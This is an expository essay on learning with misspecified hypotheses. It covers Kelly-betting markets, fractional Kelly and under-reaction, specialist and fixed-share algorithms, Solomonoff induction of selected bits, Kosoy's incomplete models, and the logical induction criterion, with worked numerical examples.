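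Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with equal starting wealth and beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 10 successes in 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior, with a peak at 2/3, even though no trader had changed their beliefs. The ln(1/prior) bound also applies, with a trader's initial share of the money as the prior, because no trader's share can exceed 100%.

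A market of Kelly bettors therefore has the same faults as Bayes' rule. Suppose two equally rich traders bet on a fair coin, one certain that the chance of heads is 0.4 and the other that it is 0.6. The opening price is 0.5, which is right, but in most long runs one trader wins nearly all the money and the price moves close to that trader's belief. A market can improve on Bayes' rule only if its traders behave differently, for instance by betting less, changing their beliefs or betting on only some questions.

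The market learns less well when traders have exponential utility, which means that their willingness to risk $100 doesn't depend on how rich they are. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) show in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* that the price then settles at the geometric mean of the traders' beliefs. Since wealth no longer affects the price, traders with a good record gain no influence, and the market learns from past outcomes only if the traders themselves do.

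### Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount

Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of what the Kelly rule recommends, usually to reduce risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is the same as betting the full Kelly amount with the belief

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)π

The trader moves part of the way toward the market price. If the trader's belief is based on 20 observations and they think the market price reflects 80, it would be reasonable to give their own belief a weight λ of 0.2. Deferring to the crowd is often wise. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the simple average of the forecasts outperformed 99.7% of the participants.

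If everyone uses the same λ, the price is still the wealth-weighted average belief, but wealth moves more slowly:

new share = (1 − λ) · old share + λ · (share under Bayes' rule)

Fractional Kelly betting resembles tempering but has a different effect on false certainty. Suppose the 0.6 trader has won almost all the money, so the price of heads is close to 0.6. Under full Kelly betting, a head multiplies the 0.4 trader's wealth by 2/3 and a tail multiplies it by 3/2, so one of each leaves it unchanged, and the price has no tendency to return toward 0.5. Tempering shrinks both changes, but they still cancel. Under fractional Kelly betting with λ = 0.2, a head multiplies the 0.4 trader's wealth by 0.933 and a tail by 1.1. One of each now increases it by 2.7%, so the poorer trader recovers. The same is true for every λ between 0 and 1, though the size of the gain varies.

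The price therefore keeps returning to 0.5. With λ = 0.2, its typical distance from 0.5 is about 0.03, by an approximate calculation. Over 10,000 tosses, its total log loss is roughly 20 higher than the perfect forecast's, while the Bayesian's is about 190 higher.

The price also responds more slowly when there is something to learn. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 traders with λ = 0.2 and a true probability of 0.5. The price had followed the event's observed frequency very closely under full Kelly betting, but now it stayed noticeably more volatile than that frequency over 150 rounds. It closely matched a frequency that gave each past round 4% less weight than the round after it, giving it a memory of about 25 rounds. Wealth was also spread more evenly than a Bayesian posterior would be.

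Beygelzimer and colleagues chose the 4% by hand to fit the curve, and it probably doesn't describe the long run, because each new outcome moves the price less as money gathers around the more accurate beliefs. With 100 beliefs spread over the whole range, some trader is likely to be nearly right, so this is close to a realizable problem, in which Bayes' rule already works well.

A trader who doesn't know which λ to use can learn it by treating their own belief and the market price as two experts. If they start with equal weight on each and update by Bayes' rule, they will always have at least half the wealth they would have had by following the better expert alone.

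### Which traders survive when all are wrong

Economists have asked whether markets eventually transfer wealth to the people with the most accurate beliefs. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event, who survives depends only on beliefs and on patience, meaning how much people value future consumption. Among equally patient traders, the market favours Bayesians whose prior includes the truth. This can fail in incomplete markets, where some risks have no claim to trade.

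In *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), they work through an example with logarithmic utility and conclude that "The market is a Bayesian learner." If nobody is right and all are equally patient, the price converges to the belief with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and it stays wrong. Patience can also outweigh accuracy, because a trader survives only if the quantity

ln(discount factor) − KL(truth‖belief)

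is as large as anyone else's. In the logarithmic example, the discount factor is the fraction of wealth a trader reinvests each period. On a fair coin, a trader who believes 0.6 and reinvests 98% scores −0.041. One who correctly believes 0.5 but reinvests 95% scores −0.051 and eventually loses everything, so the price converges to 0.6.

Such a market also loses the benefit of traders' opposite errors cancelling out, because it rewards only the most accurate trader. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* finds that if some traders give weight to the market consensus, prices can become more accurate than the most accurate trader.

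Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, asks whether a Bayesian would win against a trader with the same hypotheses who moves only a fraction λ of the way from the old weights to the Bayesian posterior. This is the formula for wealth under fractional Kelly betting, but now it describes one person's beliefs. Economists usually call this behaviour a bias. Yet Massari proves that the under-reacting trader never loses everything to the Bayesian, whatever happens. The under-reacting trader's total log loss can exceed the Bayesian's by at most

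(1/λ) · ln(1/smallest prior)

With two equally likely hypotheses and λ = 0.2, the limit is 3.5 nats, however long they trade.

The potential gain has no such limit. Massari's example uses a fair coin, hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.7, and λ = 0.2. The Bayesian converges on 0.4, the closest hypothesis, while the under-reacting trader's forecasts stay mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the Bayesian eventually loses everything. This happens whenever some blend of the hypotheses is more accurate than each of them and λ is small enough. To find the threshold here, suppose the trader has settled on 0.4 and moves a fraction λ toward 0.7. The new forecast, 0.4 + 0.3λ, is more accurate than 0.4 as long as it is below 0.6, so λ must be less than 2/3.

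One objection is that a Bayesian could add all the blends to the hypothesis class. Massari replies that this slows learning if one of the original hypotheses is true. The Bayesian's excess loss then keeps growing with ln n, and the under-reacting trader with the short list comes to dominate the market. That is correct, but the reverse holds when the truth is a blend. In the 0.4 and 0.6 example, a Bayesian with an unknown blending weight had an average excess loss of about 2.3 over 10,000 tosses, compared with roughly 20 for under-reaction, and would eventually dominate. Massari also argues that a Bayesian is certain the truth is in the class and so has no reason to add blends. This doesn't apply to a reasoner who knows that the class is misspecified.

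Under-reaction isn't always the best alternative to Bayes' rule either. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, simulated markets with four equally patient learners, who all used hypotheses equivalent to a coin with heads probability 0.3 or 0.8. One was a Bayesian and one under-reacted, moving 35% of the way to the Bayesian posterior. A third averaged the under-reacting learner's recent forecasts. The fourth applied Bayes' rule to the latest toss only and forgot everything earlier. The results depended on the coin:

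| Probability of heads | Who kept a share of the market |
|---|---|
| 0.6 on every toss | Only the averaging learner |
| 0.25 on every toss | Everyone except the forgetful learner |
| 0.75 after heads, 0.15 after tails | Only the forgetful learner |
| 0.15 after heads, 0.75 after tails | Only the averaging learner |

In the first case, the Bayesian's wealth vanished fastest. In the second, no blend of 0.3 and 0.8 beats 0.3 alone, so everyone but the forgetful learner converged on 0.3. The third coin tends to repeat its last result, which neither hypothesis allows for. The forgetful learner benefits by accident, because its forecast of heads is 0.66 after a head and 0.41 after a tail. The Bayesian settles on 0.3 regardless of the last result.

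Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that learning rules have no general ranking when the hypotheses are wrong. They find some rules that survive in any environment, but these work by imitating other traders. One such rule treats each of the other traders' forecasts as a hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule. Its accuracy eventually matches that of the best trader it copies, but using it requires knowing how every other trader in the market learns.

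## Learning a pattern that covers only part of the data

In the markets described so far, every trader has a belief about every event. A hypothesis that is wrong overall may still be exactly right about some events, such as every second bit in a sequence, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that a reasoner will come to trust it on those events.

### Right about every even bit

Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s has a 1 in every even-numbered position, while the odd-numbered bits are very hard to predict. A reasoner divides its belief equally between two experts:

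- Expert A is certain of a 1 at every even position and gives probability 1/2 to each value at odd positions.
- Expert H forecasts every odd bit correctly and with certainty. At even positions it usually agrees with A, but after every four odd bits it says the next even bit is 0 with probability 0.9.

Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, described such a pair in the comments on cousin_it's blog post *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018). He didn't specify how often H makes its bad forecast, but the shortest interval that works is four odd bits.

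Each odd bit doubles the odds on H against A, so four of them multiply the odds by 16. The eighth bit is then a 1, to which A gave probability 1 and H gave 0.1, and the odds fall by a factor of 10. Just before the eighth bit, with the odds at 16 to 1, the reasoner's probability for a 1 is

(1 × 1 + 16 × 0.1) / 17 ≈ 0.15

Every block of eight bits multiplies the odds on H by 1.6. Before the sixteenth bit, the odds are 25.6 to 1 and the forecast probability of a 1 is 0.13, which falls toward 0.10 at later multiples of eight. The reasoner expects a 0 at every eighth bit, always sees a 1, and never learns the pattern, even though A has correctly predicted every even bit.

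The regret bound still holds. Over 80 bits, A's total log loss is 27.7, H's is 23.0 and the reasoner's is 23.7, which exceeds H's by less than ln 2. The bound covers only the total, so H's good forecasts at odd positions can offset its bad ones at even positions. Following H on odd bits and A on even bits would give zero loss, but neither expert does this. Stacking with a single weight for each expert doesn't produce this combination either. In the long run, it gives A a weight of 0.31 and forecasts a 1 at every eighth bit with probability 0.38.

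This can happen even if H makes no confident errors. cousin_it replied with a version in which H treats even bits as random. With A as the other expert, each odd bit doubles the odds on H and each even bit halves them, so the forecast probability of a 1 at even positions stays at 2/3 forever.

### A true pattern that belief never settles on

It seems obvious that a reasoner's belief in a pattern should rise to 1 if the pattern starts with positive probability and the data always fit it. cousin_it had relied on this idea before finding a counterexample. The reasoner gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses:

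- All even bits are 0 and the odd bits are random.
- All odd bits are 0 and the even bits are random.

The data are all zeros. The first bit, a 0, was certain under the second hypothesis and had probability 1/2 under the first, so the reasoner's belief that all even bits are 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The second bit raises it back to 1/2. The belief alternates between these values forever, even though every even bit is 0. The reasoner's probability that the next bit is 0 also alternates, between 3/4 and 2/3.

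Garrabrant agreed with cousin_it that such examples count against Bayes' rule, but only when the real world has prior probability zero. That is the case here, because neither hypothesis is that every bit is 0.

### Specialists

Expert A loses ground to H on the odd bits because it has to forecast bits it knows nothing about. Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, develop an idea of Avrim Blum's that removes this requirement. A specialist is a forecaster that may stay silent on some rounds and is judged only on the rounds where it speaks. For log loss, their algorithm works as follows:

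1. Give each specialist a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. In each round, average the forecasts of the specialists that speak, using their current weights rescaled to add up to 1.
3. After the outcome, multiply the weight of each specialist that spoke by the probability it gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the average gave to it.
4. Leave the weights of the silent specialists unchanged.

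The update moves weight only among the specialists that spoke. If all of them speak in every round, this is Bayes' rule.

If A makes no forecasts for the odd bits, the reasoner adopts H's perfect forecasts there, and neither weight changes. At the eighth bit the weights are still equal, and the reasoner gives a 1 a probability of 0.55. The outcome then makes the odds 10 to 1 in favor of A, and the odd bits never reverse that.

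| Bit | Probability of a 1 if A forecasts every bit | Probability of a 1 if A is silent on odd bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The reasoner keeps using H on the odd bits, however small H's weight becomes, because H is the only expert that predicts them. The reasoner's total log loss over the whole sequence is at most ln 2.

The general guarantee has nearly the same proof as the original regret bound. A specialist's weight changes only when it speaks, and it can never exceed 1. Multiplying the changes together and taking logarithms shows that, for each specialist i,

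reasoner's log loss on the rounds where i speaks ≤ i's log loss on those rounds + ln(1/prior of i)

This holds for every specialist separately, so good forecasts on other bits can't compensate for ignoring A on the even bits. In a market where wealth represents posterior probability, a silent specialist corresponds to a trader who sits out a round and keeps their money.

Specialists can also greatly reduce computation. Suppose the reasoner wants to predict each bit from the five bits before it. There are 32 possible contexts, and so 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rules that assign a prediction to each context. Freund and colleagues replace these rules with 64 specialists, two for each context, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Only the two specialists for the current context make predictions in each round. The guarantee on the expected number of mistakes is the same as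 with all 4.3 billion rules. Freund and colleagues also describe sorting news articles by topic, with specialists that make predictions only when a particular word appears.

The guarantee applies only to specialists on the list, so someone must include one that predicts on even bits, either individually or as part of a larger collection. Each specialist must also predict or abstain before the outcome is revealed.

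### When the best expert changes

The best expert may also change at times nobody knows in advance. Suppose a coin's heads probability is 0.7 for 1,000 tosses and 0.3 for the next 1,000, and a Bayesian has two hypotheses, that it is always 0.7 or always 0.3. After the first half, the Bayesian's log odds favor 0.7 by about 340. Canceling that lead takes roughly another 1,000 tosses, during which the Bayesian's extra log loss is about 340 nats.

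The fixed-share algorithm in Herbster and Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998) prevents old evidence from building up in this way by adding a step to Bayes' rule. After each update, it takes a fraction α of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the other experts. With two experts and α = 0.01, neither weight can fall below 0.01 after sharing, so the 0.3 hypothesis has the larger weight about a dozen tosses after the coin changes.

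Fixed share is equivalent to Bayes' rule with a different class, in which each hypothesis is a whole sequence of experts. The first expert is equally likely to be any of the N, and before each later round there is a probability α of switching to one of the others. The ln(1/prior) bound then applies to any such sequence. Over T rounds with s switches, the regret is at most

ln N + s · ln( (N − 1)/α ) + (T − 1 − s) · ln( 1/(1 − α) )

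For the changing coin, this is 25.4 nats with α = 0.01 and 9.3 with α = 1/2,000. A smaller α increases the penalty for each switch but reduces it for each round without one, so the best α depends on how often the expert changes.

Changing α also moves fixed share from averaging to blending. With two experts, it is Bayesian model averaging at α = 0 and an equal blend at α = 1/2, because the weights are then reset to equal values before each toss.

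Fixed share doesn't solve the even-bits problem, though. H gains on A at every odd bit. For any α up to 1/2, A's weight just before each eighth bit is therefore at most one half, and the forecast probability of a 1 never exceeds 0.55. Fixed share treats switches as unpredictable, whereas a specialist can use the position of the bit.

Specialists can handle unpredictable switches too. Freund and colleagues create a specialist for every expert and every possible stretch of rounds, which repeats the expert's forecasts during that stretch and makes none in other rounds. There are infinitely many of these specialists, but they show how to run the algorithm with only one weight per expert. Unlike fixed share, the algorithm doesn't need an estimate of how often the best expert changes. Its bound is roughly ln T higher for each stretch, or about 15 nats higher in total for the changing coin.

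Another algorithm for this task, Mixing Past Posteriors, also uses the weights from earlier rounds. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) list it alongside fixed share. It reduces the extra loss from switching between experts when the same few keep returning.

### When every program is a hypothesis

A reasoner with a very large hypothesis class can sometimes learn partial patterns without specialists. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, uses every computer program as a hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some programs stop producing output, so the total probability of 0 and 1 can be less than 1. In the normalised version, the reasoner rescales the two probabilities so they add up to 1.

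*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that the normalised version learns any pattern that a program can compute, even if the remaining bits are completely unstructured. Its probability for the correct value converges to 1 on the bits the pattern covers. The unnormalised version can fail on a pattern as simple as every even-numbered bit repeating the bit before it.

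This success depends on the class containing the right programs. If no program can compute the odd bits in Garrabrant's example, H is not in the class, and adding it would again prevent the reasoner from learning about the even bits. In the discussion with cousin_it, Garrabrant argued that Solomonoff induction can succeed on such patterns only because of what its class contains, not how it combines the hypotheses. Logical induction, Garrabrant's market-based method, can still learn these patterns when someone adds hypotheses like H.

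Lattimore and colleagues left open how fast the normalised version learns. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) give the first rates in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. The error on a bit is the probability given to its wrong value, and the squared errors on a pattern's bits have a finite sum. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's upper bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the program that computes the pattern, and they don't know whether a much lower bound is possible. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly.

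A specialist does much better in principle. If a 20-bit program computes the pattern and the corresponding specialist has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, the total log loss on the pattern's bits is at most 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9. The sum of the errors can't exceed that either, because the error on each bit is never larger than the log loss on that bit.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a better limit for classification, where the reasoner sees an input and has to predict its label. For example, the rule for telling black-and-white films from colour ones is simple, but any realistic distribution over films is extremely complex, so a guarantee that requires learning both is of little use. They show that, for any inputs, the sum of squared errors on the labels grows only polynomially with the length of the rule's program, provided that the program runs within a fixed time limit.

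### Credal sets as hypotheses

Specialists choose when to forecast, but each forecast must give an exact probability. Some partial knowledge doesn't fit this form. For example, a reasoner might know only that the next symbol, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, will be odd, and have no opinion about whether it will be 1 or 3. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) handles such cases by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions.

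A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, so it contains every mixture of its members. The hypothesis "every even bit is 1" corresponds to the set of all distributions that give this statement probability 1, whatever they imply about the odd bits. Kosoy calls a convex set used in this way an incomplete model. Another incomplete model describes a sensor with three possible readings, each of which always has a probability of at least 0.1. It covers any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

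The reasoner has no prior over the distributions within the set, so an incomplete model generally has no single likelihood. "Every even bit is 1" is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for a given run of odd bits, and Bayes' rule can't use that. Kosoy instead builds a market of traders, whom the paper calls gamblers, who win money from forecasts that violate a true incomplete model:

1. If the current forecast lies outside an incomplete model, convexity guarantees a bet that every distribution in the model expects to be profitable at the forecast's prices. If the forecast gives the first sensor reading a probability of 0.04, for example, a trader can buy a $1 ticket on it for 4 cents. Every distribution in the model values that ticket at 10 cents or more.
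2. Each incomplete model has traders who look for such bets. Each trader has a limited budget, and the size of a bet varies continuously with the forecast.
3. In every round, the forecaster finds prices at which all the traders together can't make a profit, whatever happens. A fixed-point theorem proves that such prices exist.

Suppose one trader enforces a model in which an event's probability is at least 0.7, and another enforces a model in which it is at most 0.4. When the price p is between these values, the first buys 0.7 − p tickets and the second sells 2(p − 0.4). Their trades balance at p = 0.5, where the second sells 0.2 tickets to the first. If the true probability is at least 0.7, the second trader loses at least 4 cents per round on average. Once that trader's budget runs out, the price rises to 0.7 and the first trader stops buying.

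The traders as a group never profit, and each can lose only a limited amount, so none of them can make an unlimited profit. But if an incomplete model is true and the forecast keeps returning to some fixed distance outside it, the model's traders would make an unlimited profit. So when the model is true, the forecast must approach it. A similar method, defensive forecasting, chooses forecasts that betting strategies can't exploit. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) uses this method to obtain a guarantee for specialists.

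Kosoy's theorem states that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution, and there may be several. This holds even if an adversary studies the forecaster before choosing the true distribution from within a model. Kosoy describes this setting as between the realizable and unrealizable ones, because the environment has to satisfy some hypothesis but can be far more complex than the forecaster.

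Kosoy's theorem gives a weaker form of convergence than the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which covers the entire future. It guarantees that confidence about any fixed number of upcoming bits approaches 1, but doesn't guarantee confidence about all of them together. For example, a forecaster that treats future even bits as independent and gives each a 0.999 probability of being 1 is 99% confident that the next ten will all be 1, but gives probability zero to every future even bit being 1. The user has to decide in advance how much weight the measure of convergence gives to the distant future.

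The theorem also gives no rate of learning, and Kosoy doesn't analyse how much computation the forecaster needs. Because the list must be countable, the theorem doesn't directly cover a family of models with a continuous parameter. It also guarantees nothing about an incomplete model that is only nearly true. If one in a thousand even-numbered bits is 0, the model "every even-numbered bit is 1" is false, and the list would have to include a looser model that allows for the exceptions for the theorem to apply.

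*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a rate for one kind of incomplete model, which puts computable lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1. The predictor is a version of Solomonoff induction that uses a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The predictor's hypotheses can therefore refer to its own forecasts.

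Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies its forecast whenever the forecast is within the limits and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. The hypothesis can gain on the predictor only when the forecast is outside the limits, and the regret bound restricts the total gain. If K is the number of bits needed to describe the limits, the expected number of rounds on which the forecast misses the permitted range by more than ε is at most

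(K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. If the model says nothing about odd bits, the hypothesis simply copies the predictor there and its weight doesn't change, just like a silent specialist's. The result also extends to patterns that fix the probability of a bit instead of its value, which Lattimore and colleagues had left as an open question for ordinary Solomonoff induction. Kusum answers it only for the reflective version. A program can approximate a suitable reflective oracle ever more closely, but without knowing at any stage how close it has come.

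## Logical induction

The methods so far assume that the reasoner can work out what each hypothesis predicts. For three coins, that takes a few multiplications. But if the hypotheses are long computer programs, or the question is itself mathematical, the reasoner may run out of time. It is then uncertain about something that follows from its own assumptions, and the probability axioms don't allow this kind of uncertainty.

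### A far digit of π

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Someone without a computer might sensibly give it a probability of 10%. But if φ is true, it follows from ordinary mathematics, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The probability axioms say that if A implies B, then

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B)

The axioms therefore require a Bayesian to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, which rules out a probability of 10%. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the probability of φ must be 0.

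*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. Suppose you know exactly what program a computer is running but are unsure of its output. If you haven't seen the input, your uncertainty is empirical, and looking at the input would help. If you know the input but haven't had time to work through the program, your uncertainty is logical, and only more thinking helps. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem of logical uncertainty by 1950. Fermat's last theorem is a famous example. Its proof in 1994 showed that it had always followed from the axioms of mathematics, so a perfect Bayesian who accepted those axioms would never have doubted it.

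The Dutch book argument leads to the same requirement. A bookmaker who knows the digit can take a sure profit from anyone who prices φ at 10 cents, so a reasoner can avoid every sure loss only by knowing every logical fact that a bookmaker might know. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the reasoner's prices withstand bookmakers with limited computing time. The reasoner may lose some money to each of them, as long as the losses don't grow without limit.

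### Prices, proofs and traders

The framework has four parts:

- The **deductive process** supplies proofs. Each day it publishes a finite list of sentences, and the list only grows. On day n, for example, it might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The **market** gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability. Some program must be able to compute the prices.
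- A **trader** produces a formula each day that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into numbers of shares to buy or sell. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices can't make the trades jump. The trader runs in polynomial time if the time it needs to write the formula for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A **plausible world** on day n labels every sentence true or false. The labels must respect "and", "or" and "not", and must make everything on the day's list true. Some plausible worlds are logically impossible. A world in which the same digit of π is both 3 and 7 remains plausible until the list contains enough to exclude it.

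The sentences don't have to be mathematical. The deductive process could also report readings from a camera, and the market would then learn from observations and proofs together.

A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus $1 for each share it owns of a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each such share it has sold without owning. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. It has then risked a limited amount for an unlimited plausible gain. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

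A trader can make money on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this every day and exploit the market.

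The criterion doesn't require any trader to understand the subject, just as the regret bound doesn't require any hypothesis to be true.

### Why the price of a pattern approaches 1

In the earlier example of even and odd bits, a Bayesian never learned that every even bit was 1, because a rival expert kept gaining on the odd bits. Suppose now that a program prints the bits, taking longer over each one, and let φₙ be the sentence "the nth even bit is 1". Running the program proves each φₙ eventually, but perhaps long after day n. Consider a trader that follows these steps:

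1. On day n, check the price of φₙ. If it is below 90 cents, buy one share.
2. Buy nothing more until φₙ is settled, when the share is worth $1 in every plausible world.
3. Start again with that day's sentence.

The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, so it can't lose more than 90 cents. Each completed round earns more than 10 cents. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader's profit would grow without limit. In a logical inductor, the price is therefore below 90 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for 99 cents and 99.9 cents, so the price approaches $1.

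A valid trader's purchases must vary continuously with the price, so it could buy a full share at 90 cents or below, nothing at 95 cents or above, and a fraction in between. It also can't spend too long checking whether a share is settled, so it checks for a limited time each day and treats the share as unsettled until a check succeeds.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result provability induction. It applies to any sequence of provable sentences that a program can write in polynomial time, however long the proofs are. They compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

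The odd bits no longer interfere, because the trader doesn't bet on them. Under Bayes' rule, a rival that predicted the odd bits well kept gaining from them indefinitely. Here, it can profit from them only until their prices are correct. After that, it earns nothing more on the odd bits to cover bad bets on the even bits.

### Building a market that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some computable prices meet the criterion. They do this by building an algorithm from three components: a market maker, a budgeter and a trading firm.

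The market maker takes one trader's formula for the day and looks for prices at which that trader can't profit. For each sentence in the formula, it takes a trial price and calculates

new price = trial price + shares the trader would buy, cut off at 0 and 1

where sales count as negative purchases. Because the formula is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this calculation. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for $1, or sells it for nothing. None of these trades can make money in any world. The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the market maker searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the day's trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

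Continuity is essential when sentences refer to the market itself. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise, no price would satisfy the market maker. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between. If there is one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's price for the day's sentence approaches 50 cents.

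The budgeter limits a trader's losses to b dollars in every plausible world. Suppose a trader with a $3 limit is already down $1 in some world and proposes trades that could cost it another $4 there. It has only $2 left in that world, so the budgeter halves all the day's trades. A trader whose losses would never have reached the limit trades as before. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so some whole-dollar limit is high enough to leave its trades unchanged.

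The trading firm pools every polynomial-time trader. No program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the firm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when it reaches the number of steps its polynomial allows. A program that hasn't finished makes no trade that day. Trader k joins on day k. The firm runs a copy of it for each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies that copy's trades by 2^(−k−b). The most the firm can lose is therefore

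Σₖ Σ_b b · 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars

If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would exploit the market too.

Each day, the firm calculates its formula from past prices, and the market maker sets the new prices to limit the firm's gain. The firm's total gain always stays below $1, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

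As in the proof of the regret bound, the argument keeps one member's share of a total and limits everything else. It also shows how much a trader might earn. The firm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so the gain of trader k's copy with budget b is less than

3 · 2^(k+b) dollars

For trader 20 with a $1 budget, that is about $6.3 million. At 10 cents a share, the proof allows the market to underprice the even bits for this trader about 63 million times. By comparison, with a specialist of the same starting weight, 2⁻²¹, the reasoner's excess log loss on the specialist's rounds is at most 14.6.

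### What follows from the criterion

Most of the theorems have the same kind of proof as the even-bits result: if the property failed, some trader could keep making money.

The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy it at a low price and sell it at a higher one. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The limiting price is 1 for provable sentences and 0 for disprovable ones. If two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices, even when the axioms can't prove or disprove either sentence.

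Some of this consistency appears much earlier. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. By day n, the prices of the three possible outputs for input n add up to nearly $1, which reflects the fact that exactly one of them is correct. This can happen long before the program finishes, and before the prices favor the correct output.

Calibration means that about 80% of claims priced at about 80% are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for sequences of decidable claims that a program can generate in polynomial time, provided that the proportion of true claims converges. It may not converge if, for example, the claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π determines whether the claims in each cluster are all true or all false. A price of 50% is reasonable for each claim, but after a large true cluster, about 90% or more of the claims priced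 at 50% so far will have been true. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to the price.

A related theorem implies sensible prices for claims about distant digits of π. Suppose no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence of digits in which 7 appears more or less than 10% of the time. Then the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later and later digits. After the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of the claim about it goes to $0 or $1.

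Non-dogmatism means that a sentence the axioms can't disprove never has a limiting price of 0. If the price were falling to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend no more than $1. Since the sentence is never disproved, there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth $1, so the plausible gain would have no limit. The limiting price is in fact at least

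C · 2^(−κ(φ))

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. The price can still hit 0 on a particular day and recover later, whereas a Bayesian can never recover from a prior of 0.

The limiting prices also do at least as well as Solomonoff induction, up to a constant. The weighted mixture of programs behind Solomonoff induction is called the universal semimeasure, M. Add symbols b₁, b₂, … to the language, say nothing about them in the axioms, and treat them as unknown bits. For every finite string x of bits, the limiting price P∞ of the sentence that the bits are x satisfies

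P∞(x) > C · M(x)

for some positive constant C. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, as in the regret bound, shows that the total log loss of the limiting prices never exceeds M's by more than ln(1/C). The reverse isn't true, because M gives some strings far less probability than the limiting prices do, and no constant makes up the difference. But no program can compute either the limiting prices or M exactly.

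A logical inductor doesn't become certain of every true generalisation. If every even bit is 1 but the axioms can't prove that generalisation, the probability it assigns to each particular even bit being 1 still approaches 1, while the probability it assigns to "every even bit is 1" stays below 1 in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true generalisation.

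### Traders and hypotheses

A Bayesian hypothesis gains influence by giving the data a higher probability than its rivals do, whereas a trader gains by buying sentences for less than they turn out to be worth. The trader doesn't need to estimate which sentences are true. For example, if "A or B" costs less than A, a trader can buy "A or B" and sell A, whatever A and B mean. Traders therefore supply some of the logical consistency that Bayes' rule assumes. A market of Kelly bettors reproduces Bayes' rule only because each bettor has a fixed probability for every event and they all use the same betting formula.

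A Bayesian hypothesis must also give a probability to everything the reasoner might observe, but a trader can specialise in even bits, like the specialists described earlier, or in the relationship between two prices.

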